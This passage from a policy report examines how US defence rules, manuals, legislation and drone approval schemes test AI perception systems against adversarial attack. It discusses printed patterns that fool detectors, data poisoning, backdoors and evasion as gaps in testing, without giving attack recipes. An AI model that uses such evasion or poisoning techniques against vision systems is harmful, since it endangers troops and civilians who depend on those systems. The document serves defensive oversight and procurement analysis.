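| Armed drone that tracks and attacks a target chosen by its operator | Yes | No |
| Armed drone that selects and attacks targets by itself | Yes | Usually, before development and again before fielding |

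The drones that Xie and colleagues deceived would be in the first row if an army bought them for reconnaissance. An unarmed drone's mistake can still kill people if a gun crew fires at what the drone reports. The think tank CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, argues for treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would require changing the definitions and could bring the scouting drone's detector under the testing rules.

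For weapons within its scope, the Department of Defense requires both developmental and operational testing, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Testers must confirm that the AI "is robust according to design requirements" and that the service can quickly reprogram it with new data. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The service must also watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require more testing.

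The reference to design requirements is a weak point. If a programme's requirements mention only rain and dust, testers can satisfy that provision without testing the weapon against a single adversarial pattern. The general rule about adaptive adversaries still applies, but the directive doesn't list attacks or set a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of trials. It leaves those details to other offices, test manuals and each programme. A supplier will encounter the directive mainly through a specification and a test plan, so its obligations depend on how well those documents are written.

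Weapons that select their own targets need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, except for certain defensive and non-lethal uses. At the second review, the officials must verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. A modified version needs a new review if the expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules, so an urgent programme must still test the weapon.

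A separate document, the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, defines "robust AI". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of that plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In February, the office in charge had filled three of its ten positions for this work. This suggests that programmes are getting less help with the detail than the directive assumes, though it does not show that any particular weapon went untested. The Pentagon told reporters in 2023 that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders can hardly check whether one was tested.

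### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum does not specify which testing rules to change. The update must follow the memorandum's general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while using rigorous testing to ensure that AI is reliable, robust and controllable. A drafter could cite that policy to justify either more testing or less.

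No revised directive appears to have come out by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the department may have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 text is the latest known version, and there is no public evidence that the testing rules have become stricter or looser. In the outside debate about definitions, Tan (2026) favours an update over a rewrite in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, while CSIS wants a new definition.

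The memorandum's definition of robustness is also too loose to help much with perception attacks. It refers to maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, but does not mention an adversary. Another passage requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. Taken literally, this would forbid agencies from buying any drone if an enemy had a pattern that could fool its perception system. No supplier could promise that no enemy had such a pattern.

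The passage makes most sense as a ban on vendors switching off or altering their products, which is probably what the drafters had in mind. In *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026), former officials said the memorandum came out of the administration's dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, over limits on military use.

Two other orders in the White House memorandum could do more to secure AI perception than a new directive would. They required defence and intelligence agencies to produce baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing AI used in national security by 3 October 2026. The standard methods could specify which attacks to test, what to measure and how many trials to run, which the directive does not. The agencies had to submit both the practices and the methods for review before publication, and some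 of the methods may be classified. It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline.

### The test criteria proposed in the Senate

While the department was due to revise its directive, some senators wanted to put much of the existing version into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) would make the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and AI capabilities work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The bill's twelve criteria include testing under possible enemy actions, repeated cyber tests where relevant, proof that the service can quickly reprogram the algorithms, and renewed tests after changes. Most come almost word for word from the directive.

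If enacted, the requirements in Coons and Reed's bill would be harder to remove than the directive's, because the department can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. But the bill is weaker on perception attacks in two respects. It omits the directive's most specific wording on the subject, a requirement for resilience against "adversarial attacks and spoofing". It would also let each approval stand for three years and cover substantially similar versions, without the directive's rule that new countermeasures can require a new review. An approval could therefore remain in force after an opponent had captured a drone and studied it.

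The bill, like the directive, exempts unarmed platforms. But the exemptions apply to "categories of autonomous weapon systems", while the duties extend to AI capabilities in general, so a scouting drone's detector might be subject to the duties even though the drone is exempt.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included similar language in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027, which it finished on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the committee text as largely following the Coons-Reed bill, with the Republican majority's agreement. The text adds a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could reveal attacks that testers had not thought of, if someone works out why the software failed. The committee would give the main responsibility to a test office whose budget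 the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The criteria approved in committee have no legal force unless both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. That had not happened when the Arms Control Association described the draft in its July/August issue. Suppliers should check that the criteria are in the final act for fiscal 2027 before planning tests around them.

### Speed against testing

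The administration argues that earlier governments let bureaucracy slow the adoption of AI while rivals fielded their own systems with little concern for human oversight. Its plans depend on large numbers of low-cost unmanned systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo, obtained by Vincent, that calls for a new command for unmanned forces to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo includes "winning the cost exchange" in the command's mission. The department similarly justifies its review of CMMC as a way to lower barriers for smaller firms.

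Perception attacks provide some support for this argument. If an opponent finds a pattern that fools a detector, the best response may be to field a retrained detector within days, and a long approval process would keep the vulnerable one in service. If a pattern makes a cheap reconnaissance drone lose its target, the unit can send another drone.

A week after the president signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how a hurried revision would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. He is particularly concerned that an adversary could manipulate "hastily fielded systems" into causing such an incident, and that an ally might then restrict American bases or overflights. The letter cites no case of this, and the experiments described earlier did not involve weapons. The concern is still reasonable, because those experiments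 showed that a stranger with a printed object can influence where a commercial drone flies.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Coons and Reed would make it the department's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and the White House memorandum calls for rigorous testing. The two sides differ over whether the department should be free to relax its own testing rules. A service can also update software quickly without testing it less, if it keeps a set of attacks ready and runs them against each new version.

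The table lists each demand, whom it binds and its status.

| Demand | Whom it binds | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| AI security policy and review of current practice (Section 1512) | Defense Department | Yes; due 16 June and 31 August 2026, delivery unclear |
| Security framework for acquired AI (Section 1513) | Defense Department | Yes, but without a deadline; status update due 16 June 2026, delivery unclear |
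| Contract rules based on that framework (Section 1513) | Defense Department, which must write them; contractors once their contracts include them | The duty to write them is; the rules have no deadline |
| DFARS clause 252.204-7012, NIST controls and incident reporting | Contractors whose contracts include them | Yes; they protect information and computers, not perception |
| CMMC self-assessment | Contractors whose contracts require it | Yes |
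| CMMC outside and government assessments | Contractors at Levels 2 and 3 | Suspended on 13 July 2026, though some government-led assessments continue; outcome of the review unclear |
| Testing against adaptive adversaries (Directive 3000.09) | Defense Department, for armed systems; suppliers only through their contracts | Yes, in the 2023 version, unless an unpublished revision has replaced it |
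| Revision of Directive 3000.09 (NSPM-11) | Defense Department | Order in force; due 3 September 2026, no public version known |
| Baseline security practices and standard test methods (NSPM-11) | Defence and intelligence agencies | Order in force; due 3 October 2026, delivery unclear |
| Test criteria in the Coons-Reed bill and the Senate committee's draft | Defense Department and its test director, if enacted | No; committee approval on 10 June 2026 |

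## How the US military tests perception against attack

Directive 3000.09 leaves most testing details to other documents. For AI, the main one is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing and has been in force since 9 December 2024. In operational testing, real users try a system in realistic conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Live-fire testing examines whether a system survives enemy action and, if it is a weapon, what it does to its target.

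The manual applies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems however the department buys them, and it is not limited to weapons. It therefore covers an unarmed scouting drone that is not subject to the directive's testing rules.

The manual does not cover generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and reward) or "other advanced types of AI". The department intends to add these once it has mature ways to test them. Ordinary object detectors learn from labelled pictures, so the manual covers them. A vision-language model probably counts as generative AI because it composes its answers. If so, the manual has no procedure for testing it against printed signs. It is also unclear what a programme should do with a vehicle that combines an ordinary detector with a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

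### From the strategy to the first tests

Suppose the Army wants an unarmed robot that drives ahead of a convoy and reports the vehicles it sees. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, works with a test team that must include experts in AI. They need a test strategy, which under the manual must describe how the team will build and maintain its test data, which measures it will use and how it will monitor the robot in service. The manual lists accuracy, precision and recall, and calls for further measures suited to the mission. If the Army cares about attacks, this is the time to add an attack success rate, because the detailed test plans and the budget follow from the strategy.

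The strategy must also include data cards and model cards. A data card records where a dataset came from, how it was collected and labelled, and what it is for. The robot's data card might show that a subcontractor supplied half the images, which would tell testers where someone could have added poisoned images. A model card describes a model's intended use and how it scored in relevant conditions. The manual's definition of a model card doesn't mention attacks, so a supplier could complete one correctly using only results from rain, dust and darkness.

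Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check the specification. The Department of Defense has published two guidebooks for this stage. One of them, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), explains why testers can no longer test everything. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters with no plain meaning, small changes in the input can alter its output, and developers keep changing the model during testing. A good result on one set of images is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on the next. The guidebook's main advice is to involve testers from the start of development, supplement physical tests with mathematical proofs where possible, and make sure that each requirement is testable.

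That last piece of advice matters a great deal for perception attacks. A team can test whether the robot reports a truck in at least 45 of 50 passes when the truck's roof carries a printed pattern designed by someone with a copy of the detector, but nobody can test whether the robot is "resilient against adversarial attack".

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, such as the robot. It acknowledges that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or untestable. Its recommended methods include adversarial testing, run-time assurance (separate software that steps in when the system misbehaves) and cognitive instrumentation, which records the machine's internal decisions during a test. After a failed run, this recording could show whether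 the robot missed the truck or saw it and then mishandled the report.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office has developed a shared set of software tools for these measurements, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), mainly for models that classify images or detect objects. Some of the tools check the data for problems such as duplicates, gaps and drift away from the training set. Others measure how well a model performs, how much it degrades under blur, haze and similar natural changes, and how much it degrades on deliberately altered images. Measuring the last two separately guards against a supplier passing off a weather test as an attack test. But the tools mostly score a model on sets of pictures, so a good score has the usual weakness of frame-level figures.

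The department also has a new manual for cyber tests during development, number 5000.103, dated 25 February 2026. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as setting policy and procedures for all of the department's systems, which makes conventional security testing a normal part of the robot's development. These tests are the natural place to check whether an intruder could reach the training data, steal the model or alter pictures on their way to the processor. They may not cover a pattern on a truck's roof, because it involves no intrusion, so the test plan has to include that attack explicitly.

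### The dataset withheld from the developer

The manual distinguishes four datasets, and what matters most is who gets to see them:

| Dataset | Use | Developer has it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well it learns and tuning its settings | Yes |
| Test | Measuring the finished model in the same way on both sides | Yes |
| Independent test | Judging how the model performs in operations | No |

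A developer who knows the test pictures can tune a model to them, even unintentionally. The independent set must therefore share no pictures with the other three, and the government's testers must keep it to themselves. The programme manager and the testers jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain it. The set must represent real operations and include both familiar and unfamiliar examples. For the robot, an unfamiliar example might be a truck in snow when all the training pictures came from a desert.

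The rule against shared pictures still allows near-duplicates. A team could put one video frame in the training set and another, taken a tenth of a second later, in the independent set without breaking the rule as written. Because the two frames show nearly the same scene, the model would score too well. Splitting the data by place and date would be safer.

Withheld data is also a weaker test against attackers than against weather. The stated purpose of the unfamiliar examples is to show robustness to "diverse and changing operational and environmental conditions". The set must allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs", which can include hostile patterns but need not. Even if testers include them, a collection of photographed patterns is a poor substitute for an opponent. The umbrella patterns worked far less well against models they were not designed for, so a detector could pass a test on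 hundreds of withheld pictures only because nobody had designed a pattern for it. To test the detector fairly, testers must attack that specific model, so they need access to it.

The independent set also provides weaker evidence once testers show the developer which pictures the robot got wrong, because the developer can then train on similar ones. The manual suggests that the set should grow over time, and programmes would benefit from budgeting for new pictures after each round.

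### Where attack tests are optional and where they are compulsory

The manual uses different verbs for attack testing at different stages. When testers examine the model by itself, their work "may include" tracking its performance under adversarial attacks. Elsewhere, "robustness against adversarial inputs" appears in brackets as an example of what a test could measure. A test team could leave attacks out of the model-only stage and still comply.

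Integrated testing, with the model installed in the vehicle, is compulsory. Testers must examine how the model works with the other components and with its users, and the consequences of its errors and vulnerabilities. They must also consider the effects of compressing or converting the model. The compressed version on a small vehicle's chip may behave differently from the detector that the supplier demonstrated on a large computer, and attack results for the larger version may not apply to it.

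Next, the Army's own operational test agency tries the robot with soldiers. Among other things, it must assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. This could matter in an attack, because the pattern on a truck's roof achieves little if a soldier watching the video sees the truck that the robot hasn't reported. The agency must also define an adequate test. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real environment, but neither measure takes an opponent into account.

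The manual requires testing against attacks in live-fire testing, where survivability tests "must" include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the additional ways an attacker could exploit the data, the model and the sensors. These requirements are more specific than anything in Section 1512 or 1513, neither of which names evasion. The manual defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it produces inaccurate results, which clearly includes a pattern on a roof.

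The other terms are less clear. "Interrogation" means querying a system to obtain information, which an attacker might do to prepare an evasion attack. "Extraction" presumably refers to model theft, as in NIST's taxonomy, but the manual defines it as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques", which describes ordinary data analysis. The manual does not define "counter-AI techniques". A test plan should therefore spell out each attack rather than copy the list.

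A programme might also avoid the obligation. The manual repeatedly qualifies survivability and lethality with "as applicable", and other rules determine how much live-fire testing a system needs. A manager could argue that a cheap, expendable robot isn't meant to survive. That may be reasonable for armour plating, but a robot that can't detect enemy trucks is useless even if it never comes under fire.

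A team that skips attacks at the model stage may also not discover a serious vulnerability until the robot is nearly finished, when retraining the detector means repeating earlier tests. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees such tests for the whole department. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) makes the general case for testing sooner, because cyber vulnerabilities and other shortfalls are much cheaper and easier to fix early in development. The easiest improvement to the manual would be to change "may" to "must" for adversarial attacks on models that interpret sensor data.

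Testers can stage some of this in simulation. The manual encourages them to connect a real vehicle to a simulated environment to explore rare or dangerous situations. They have to check how faithfully the simulation represents the vehicle and its surroundings. For printed patterns, that check should include how colours and edges look through the robot's camera, since Shrestha and colleagues' physical trials were too few to confirm or refute their simulation.

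The manual sets no pass mark for any of these attacks. It refers to "required performance metrics" that each programme defines in its requirements, but it gives no maximum attack success rate, minimum number of trials or description of the attacker's knowledge. This is reasonable because a single figure could hardly suit both a mine-hunting submarine and a quadcopter. But, as under the directive, a robot can fail a requirement about patterns only if the programme has written one.

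The process ends with a report in which the test organisations assess how effective, suitable and survivable the robot is. Officials then decide whether to buy and field it. If testers report that a printed pattern can blind the robot, officials can still buy it, but somebody must knowingly accept the risk. The manual requires monitoring in service and criteria for when to test again, but it sets no deadline for testers to act on a new attack.

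### What binds the Army and what is advice

In this example, the Army must follow the two manuals but not the guidebooks. The guidebook on autonomous systems is, in its own words, "not a directive", and the one on AI-enabled systems offers consensus-based guidance. Manual 5000.101 tasks the chief digital and AI office with coordinating common test tools, but it does not require a programme to use JATIC. Like the directive, these documents can bind the robot's maker only through its contract.

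The Department of War does not appear to have amended Manual 5000.101. The official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, has entries up to 10 July 2026 and shows no change to the manual since it came out. An amendment may follow, because DOT&E promises in its annual report to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. The office wants to merge contractor, developmental and operational testing as far as possible and to use data from all three. This could improve testing against perception attacks by bringing testers in while the developer can still change the model, but it could also weaken it by making the government rely more on tests that the supplier designed and ran.

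### What testers need from the supplier

Testers need the architecture and weights (the trained parameters that determine its output) of the robot's detector to attack it as a well-informed enemy would. They need the training data to look for signs of poisoning and to confirm that the independent set really is independent, and the training settings to check the developer's results. According to the manual, testers should raise all of these with the programme manager before the department signs a contract, along with access to the developer's computing environment and its safety documents.

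The programme manager must then ensure that the test team gets the datasets, the trained models and the "associated data rights", which determine what the government may do with material that the supplier owns. A copy of the weights is of limited use if the contract forbids the Army to give them to a red team (specialists who play the opponent) at another agency or company. DARPA's SABER programme is trying to build such a team, and it would need the same permission.

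If the contract omits access, the programme manager needs the supplier's consent to do what the manual requires. The Army can try to buy access later, but by then it has chosen the robot and the supplier can charge a high price. Otherwise, it can test the robot from outside. Such a test is still worth doing, as the umbrella attacks on commercial drones showed. But a failed attack from outside is weak evidence that the robot is secure, because an enemy who captures one may attack it much more effectively. Without the training data, testers would also have little chance of finding a backdoor.

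There is no well-documented public case of an AI programme that ran into this problem, but testers have had trouble getting data on more conventional equipment. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports an example from a December 2025 review of weapons testing by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Air Force officials struggled to get data on the T-7A training jet in time, and cybersecurity rules made it hard to transfer large files. Nothing suggests that the contract had left out access, so the case shows that a contractual right to data may not be enough. Training sets for vision models are also very large, so they could be hard to transfer for the same reason.

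GAO recommended, among other things, that the department require developmental and operational testers to contribute to the plan for each purchase. The planning stage would be the obvious time to ask for weights and data. The department fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

A separate manual, 5010.12 of November 2025, sets out how the department acquires technical and software data from contractors. According to the acquisition website AFACPO, it covers every phase from the invitation to bid until after the award and replaces a 1993 version. The manual should make data requests more uniform. A buyer should still name weights, training data and labels, since a supplier might argue that a general clause on technical data or software does not cover them.

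### The test office after the cuts

DOT&E would be well placed to object if a programme left hostile patterns out of its test plan. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them. For programmes on its oversight list, the director reviews test plans and decides whether a programme may depart from Manual 5000.101. Other programmes must also follow the manual, but without that outside check.

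On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Published figures for the cut differ because they start from different counts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, so the number of civilian posts fell by 76%. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who counted 94 people, including 12 from the military, which makes the cut about half.

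GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the authorised civilian posts by unit. Its figures for May 2025 add up to 89 rather than 126, but they show where the losses fell:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
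| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber unit has nearly recovered, but the land unit, which would presumably oversee the convoy robot, has about a quarter of its former posts. Hegseth's order also led to the closure of a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The closure is probably a bigger loss for AI than the totals suggest.

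There are no full budget figures in dollars. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a letter of 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the armed services committees, put the budget cut at almost 80% (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The Arms Control Association puts the proposed cut at two-thirds.

Hegseth's stated reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that "do not support operational agility or resource efficiency". He has since applied a similar view to procurement more broadly, saying in a November 2025 speech quoted by Scanlon, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument is that waiting years for equipment is the greater danger to troops, so the department should accept more failed purchases to avoid it. This argument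 is weak where a flaw stays hidden until an enemy exploits it, as a vulnerability to a particular pattern well might.

Robert Behler, who led the office during the first Trump administration, said the cuts would stop it from meeting its obligations to Congress, CBS News reported. Warren and Norcross want the department to reverse the cuts. They cite Section 904 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Defense Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and say the department has produced no analysis to justify the reorganisation. Sources told Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, that the cuts were partly triggered by the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile defence project.

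GAO's audit gives the critics considerable support. The remaining staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which matters for vehicles that an enemy may jam or spoof. The department also stopped a support contract, which disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. It identified a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case where this had happened.

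The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. The "middle tier", a purchasing route meant to get new equipment into service faster, is more worrying for unmanned systems. According to Scanlon, only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts were on the list in February 2026. The office's staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Manual 5000.101 makes attacks on AI compulsory in live-fire testing, so a robot that didn't undergo it could reach troops without anyone having tried to deceive its cameras.

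Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether that has happened. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from public view on its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports the official explanation, that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern has some basis, because a report that a certain detector fails against a certain pattern would help an enemy. But these reports were already public, and the law requires a version that the office can release. At first, the office took down the links but not the files. The watchdog group POGO found the files still on the department's website on 17 August and posted its own copies.

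## How small drones are approved for purchase

The Pentagon is buying tens of thousands of small drones. It chooses them mainly through a list of approved models, called the Blue List, and a series of flying contests, called Gauntlets. The list grew out of laws about where drones and their parts come from, and those laws still determine most of what an assessor checks.

### The country-of-origin rules

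Section 848 of the defence act for fiscal 2020 bars the department from buying or using drones that are made in China or contain certain Chinese parts, such as cameras, radios and flight controllers. The act for fiscal 2023 extended the ban to more countries. The American Security Drone Act, part of the act for fiscal 2024, applied a similar ban to federal agencies in general.

*Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in July 2025, lets colonels and Navy captains buy the "absolute minimum quantities" of banned equipment for research, training and testing. Generals and admirals may buy it for a few other purposes, including counterterrorism and electronic warfare. Only Hegseth or his deputy can grant further waivers under the American Security Drone Act.

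These bans protect mainly against spying, sabotage and dependence on a rival's factories. They are somewhat relevant to perception attacks, because a supplier influenced by a hostile government could plant a backdoor in a model, but a printed pattern may fool an American detector as easily as a Chinese one.

### Getting onto the Blue List

Congress wrote the sourcing rules but set up no agency to certify that drones meet them (DroneXL, *Blue UAS Cleared List*). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, took on that role in 2020 with a list of five drones called Blue UAS (unmanned aircraft system). By early 2026 the list had more than 50. The Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA) took it over in December 2025. DIU (2025) said the aim was to turn it from a certification programme into "a true marketplace".

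A supplier can apply by submitting a completed checklist and supporting documents through an online portal (Kaneshiro, 2026, *DCMA accelerates Blue List process*). The supplier then hires a Recognized Assessor to examine the drone and file a report, which DCMA uses to decide whether to list the drone. DIU chose six organisations to serve as assessors (Defense Daily, *Drone Assessors Selected To Help DIU Speed Inclusion On Blue UAS List*).

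Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors* divides the assessment into three parts. Assessors investigate who owns and controls the company. They take the drone apart to trace where its electronics came from, instead of trusting the parts list, and check the origin of its software and firmware. Finally, they look for security holes by analysing the code and running penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.

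Hegseth's memorandum created faster routes to approval. After testing, a general or senior civilian in the chain of command can use DIU's checklist to certify American-made drones that comply with the law. For foreign products and unfamiliar American ones with complex supply chains, any of several defence agencies can certify them on its own, and must respond within 14 days. A colonel can buy drones that aren't on the list if they meet the origin laws and stay off the department's networks. Troops who build a drone from listed critical components need no further certificate.

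It is unclear whether every listed drone has passed a penetration test. Kaneshiro describes the assessor's job only as checking compliance with the defence acts. According to UAS Vision's *DIU Announces Two-Tiered System for Blue UAS*, DIU planned in 2025 to let companies join the list on the basis of such a check. Each service would then decide whether to grant an authority to operate, the formal permission to use a system. A separate tier, Blue UAS Select, was for drones that already had this authority. Yet the Department of Defense memorandum states that everything on the list has it. A buyer who cares about the radio link may want to ask for the penetration test report.

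Approval has no published expiry date. DIU said that listed drones would need recurring reassessments but did not say how often. Under the memorandum, DCMA must check samples for compliance.

### The industry's Green scheme

AUVSI, the trade association for unmanned vehicles, launched Green UAS in February 2023 for buyers outside the Pentagon, such as other federal agencies and utilities. AUVSI assesses and certifies the drones itself. Green UAS has the same cybersecurity and supply-chain requirements as Blue UAS and adds a check of remote operations and connectivity, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *AUVSI Announces Green UAS Certification for Four Drone Platforms*. The published descriptions give no fixed term for the certificate.

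A Green certificate can also lead to a Blue listing. AUVSI, one of the six Recognized Assessors, says that completing the Green process fully satisfies DIU's current requirements (Journal of Cyber Policy, *AUVSI Announced as a Blue UAS Recognized Assessor*). DIU requires assessors to be free of conflicts of interest, but AUVSI has an obvious conflict to manage because it is a trade association that certifies its own industry's products. The government has the final say over the Blue List, which gives some protection against that conflict.

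### What a listing tells a buyer about perception

The published descriptions of Blue and Green UAS do not mention any test in which someone tries to deceive the drone's vision software. Penetration testers look for ways into the system, but an attacker could deceive the software without breaking in, for example by putting a pattern on a truck's roof. Penetration testers might still find a weakness that matters for perception, such as an unprotected video link. The table shows what a buyer can infer from a Blue listing.

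| Buyer's question | What a listing shows |
|---|---|
| Did a banned country supply the camera? | No, as far as the assessor could trace it |
| Can an intruder take over the radio link? | Testers found no unacceptable weakness, if they tested for one |
| Where did the detector's training data come from? | Nothing in the published criteria |
| Could a printed pattern make the drone miss a truck or approach too close? | Nothing in the published criteria |
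| Is the drone running the same model that the assessor saw? | Not necessarily |

The answer to the last question depends partly on how far the department has carried out Hegseth's plans. The Department of Defense memorandum calls for software updates within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check, and for daily data collection so that models can be retrained overnight. Overnight retraining would help a unit respond to a new attack, but it would also help an opponent poison the data with staged scenes. An automated check for malicious code would probably not detect that the new model had learned to ignore trucks with a certain marking.

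Hegseth also wants the list to include user ratings, test performance and lessons from training. If units tried to deceive their drones in exercises and recorded the results there, other buyers could see which models had failed.

### The Gauntlet contests

The Drone Dominance Program is a two-year effort to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027 for about $1.1 billion. Each of its four main rounds begins with a Gauntlet, in which soldiers fly the competing drones on missions, and the results determine who gets orders. "We are not buying drones based on paper requirements," officials wrote in a statement (DefenseScoop, *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*).

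In the first Gauntlet, evaluators measured how accurately each drone struck, how long it took to set up and how quickly its operator found the target, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. Soldiers rated how easy each drone was to use. Skycutter, a British company, won with a drone that can receive commands through a fibre-optic cable.

Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes two missions in the second round. In one, operators had to find and hit targets about 20 kilometres away. In the other, they attacked from less than two kilometres away in places such as buildings, trenches and thick vegetation. The plans called for unscripted scenarios with moving targets, by day and night, under continuous jamming of radio links and satellite navigation. To reach this round, companies had to pass a qualifying round and deliver 120 drones on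 time.

| | Gauntlet 1 | Gauntlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Fort Benning, February to March 2026 | Fort Carson, late summer 2026 |
| Entrants | 26 companies | 19 companies with 23 drone models |
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Training for operators | Two hours | Four days |
| Range | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 km |
| Companies on the leaderboard | 11 | 9 |
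| Drones | About 30,000 ordered | About 60,000 planned |

Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that Perennial Autonomy won the long-range mission in Gauntlet 2, while Neros won at close quarters and came third at long range. Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that the department had ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial by 1 October.

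Published accounts of the two Gauntlets mention no decoys, camouflage or patterns designed to fool vision software. The soldiers who wrote the scenarios may have included some, but the programme has not published any results for them.

The jamming makes this gap more important. An operator can't steer a drone that has lost its radio link, so the supplier has to provide a link that resists jamming, a cable, or software that can finish the attack without the operator. The programme did not require autonomy in Gauntlet 2, but told companies that automatic target recognition and a "robust pixel lock", which keeps the drone on a chosen target, would probably give them an edge. Neros says its winning drone can fly itself to a target the operator has selected. The contest encourages suppliers to rely more on AI perception but, as far as is known, doesn't test whether an opponent can deceive it.

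### Whether a contest can replace a robustness test

The Gauntlets have advantages over laboratory tests. Soldiers fly complete drones, and evaluators score whether the mission succeeded, which avoids the problem with frame-level scores. The contests also take place about every six months, so a supplier can't rely on an old result for long.

They are nevertheless a poor substitute for an attack by specialists, because random flying would almost never include a pattern that an opponent had designed for the drone's detector. Gauntlet 2 averaged about 81 flights per drone model. If one model had succeeded on every flight, its true failure rate would probably be below 3.6%, by the same arithmetic as for Shrestha and colleagues' printed patches, but only in conditions like those of the contest. If five of those flights had met a deceptive pattern and the drone had succeeded on all five, the attack's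 true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

A ranking also shows only how the drones compare with each other. They could all share a weakness, and the winner would still get the largest order. A good score may also reflect the pilot's skill, since a skilled pilot may notice a decoy that would have fooled the software. The programme describes its first leaderboard only as "a snapshot" of how the invited companies performed on particular missions.

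Winning a Gauntlet does not exempt a drone from the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101. It is not clear from published accounts whether the winning drones have undergone those tests.

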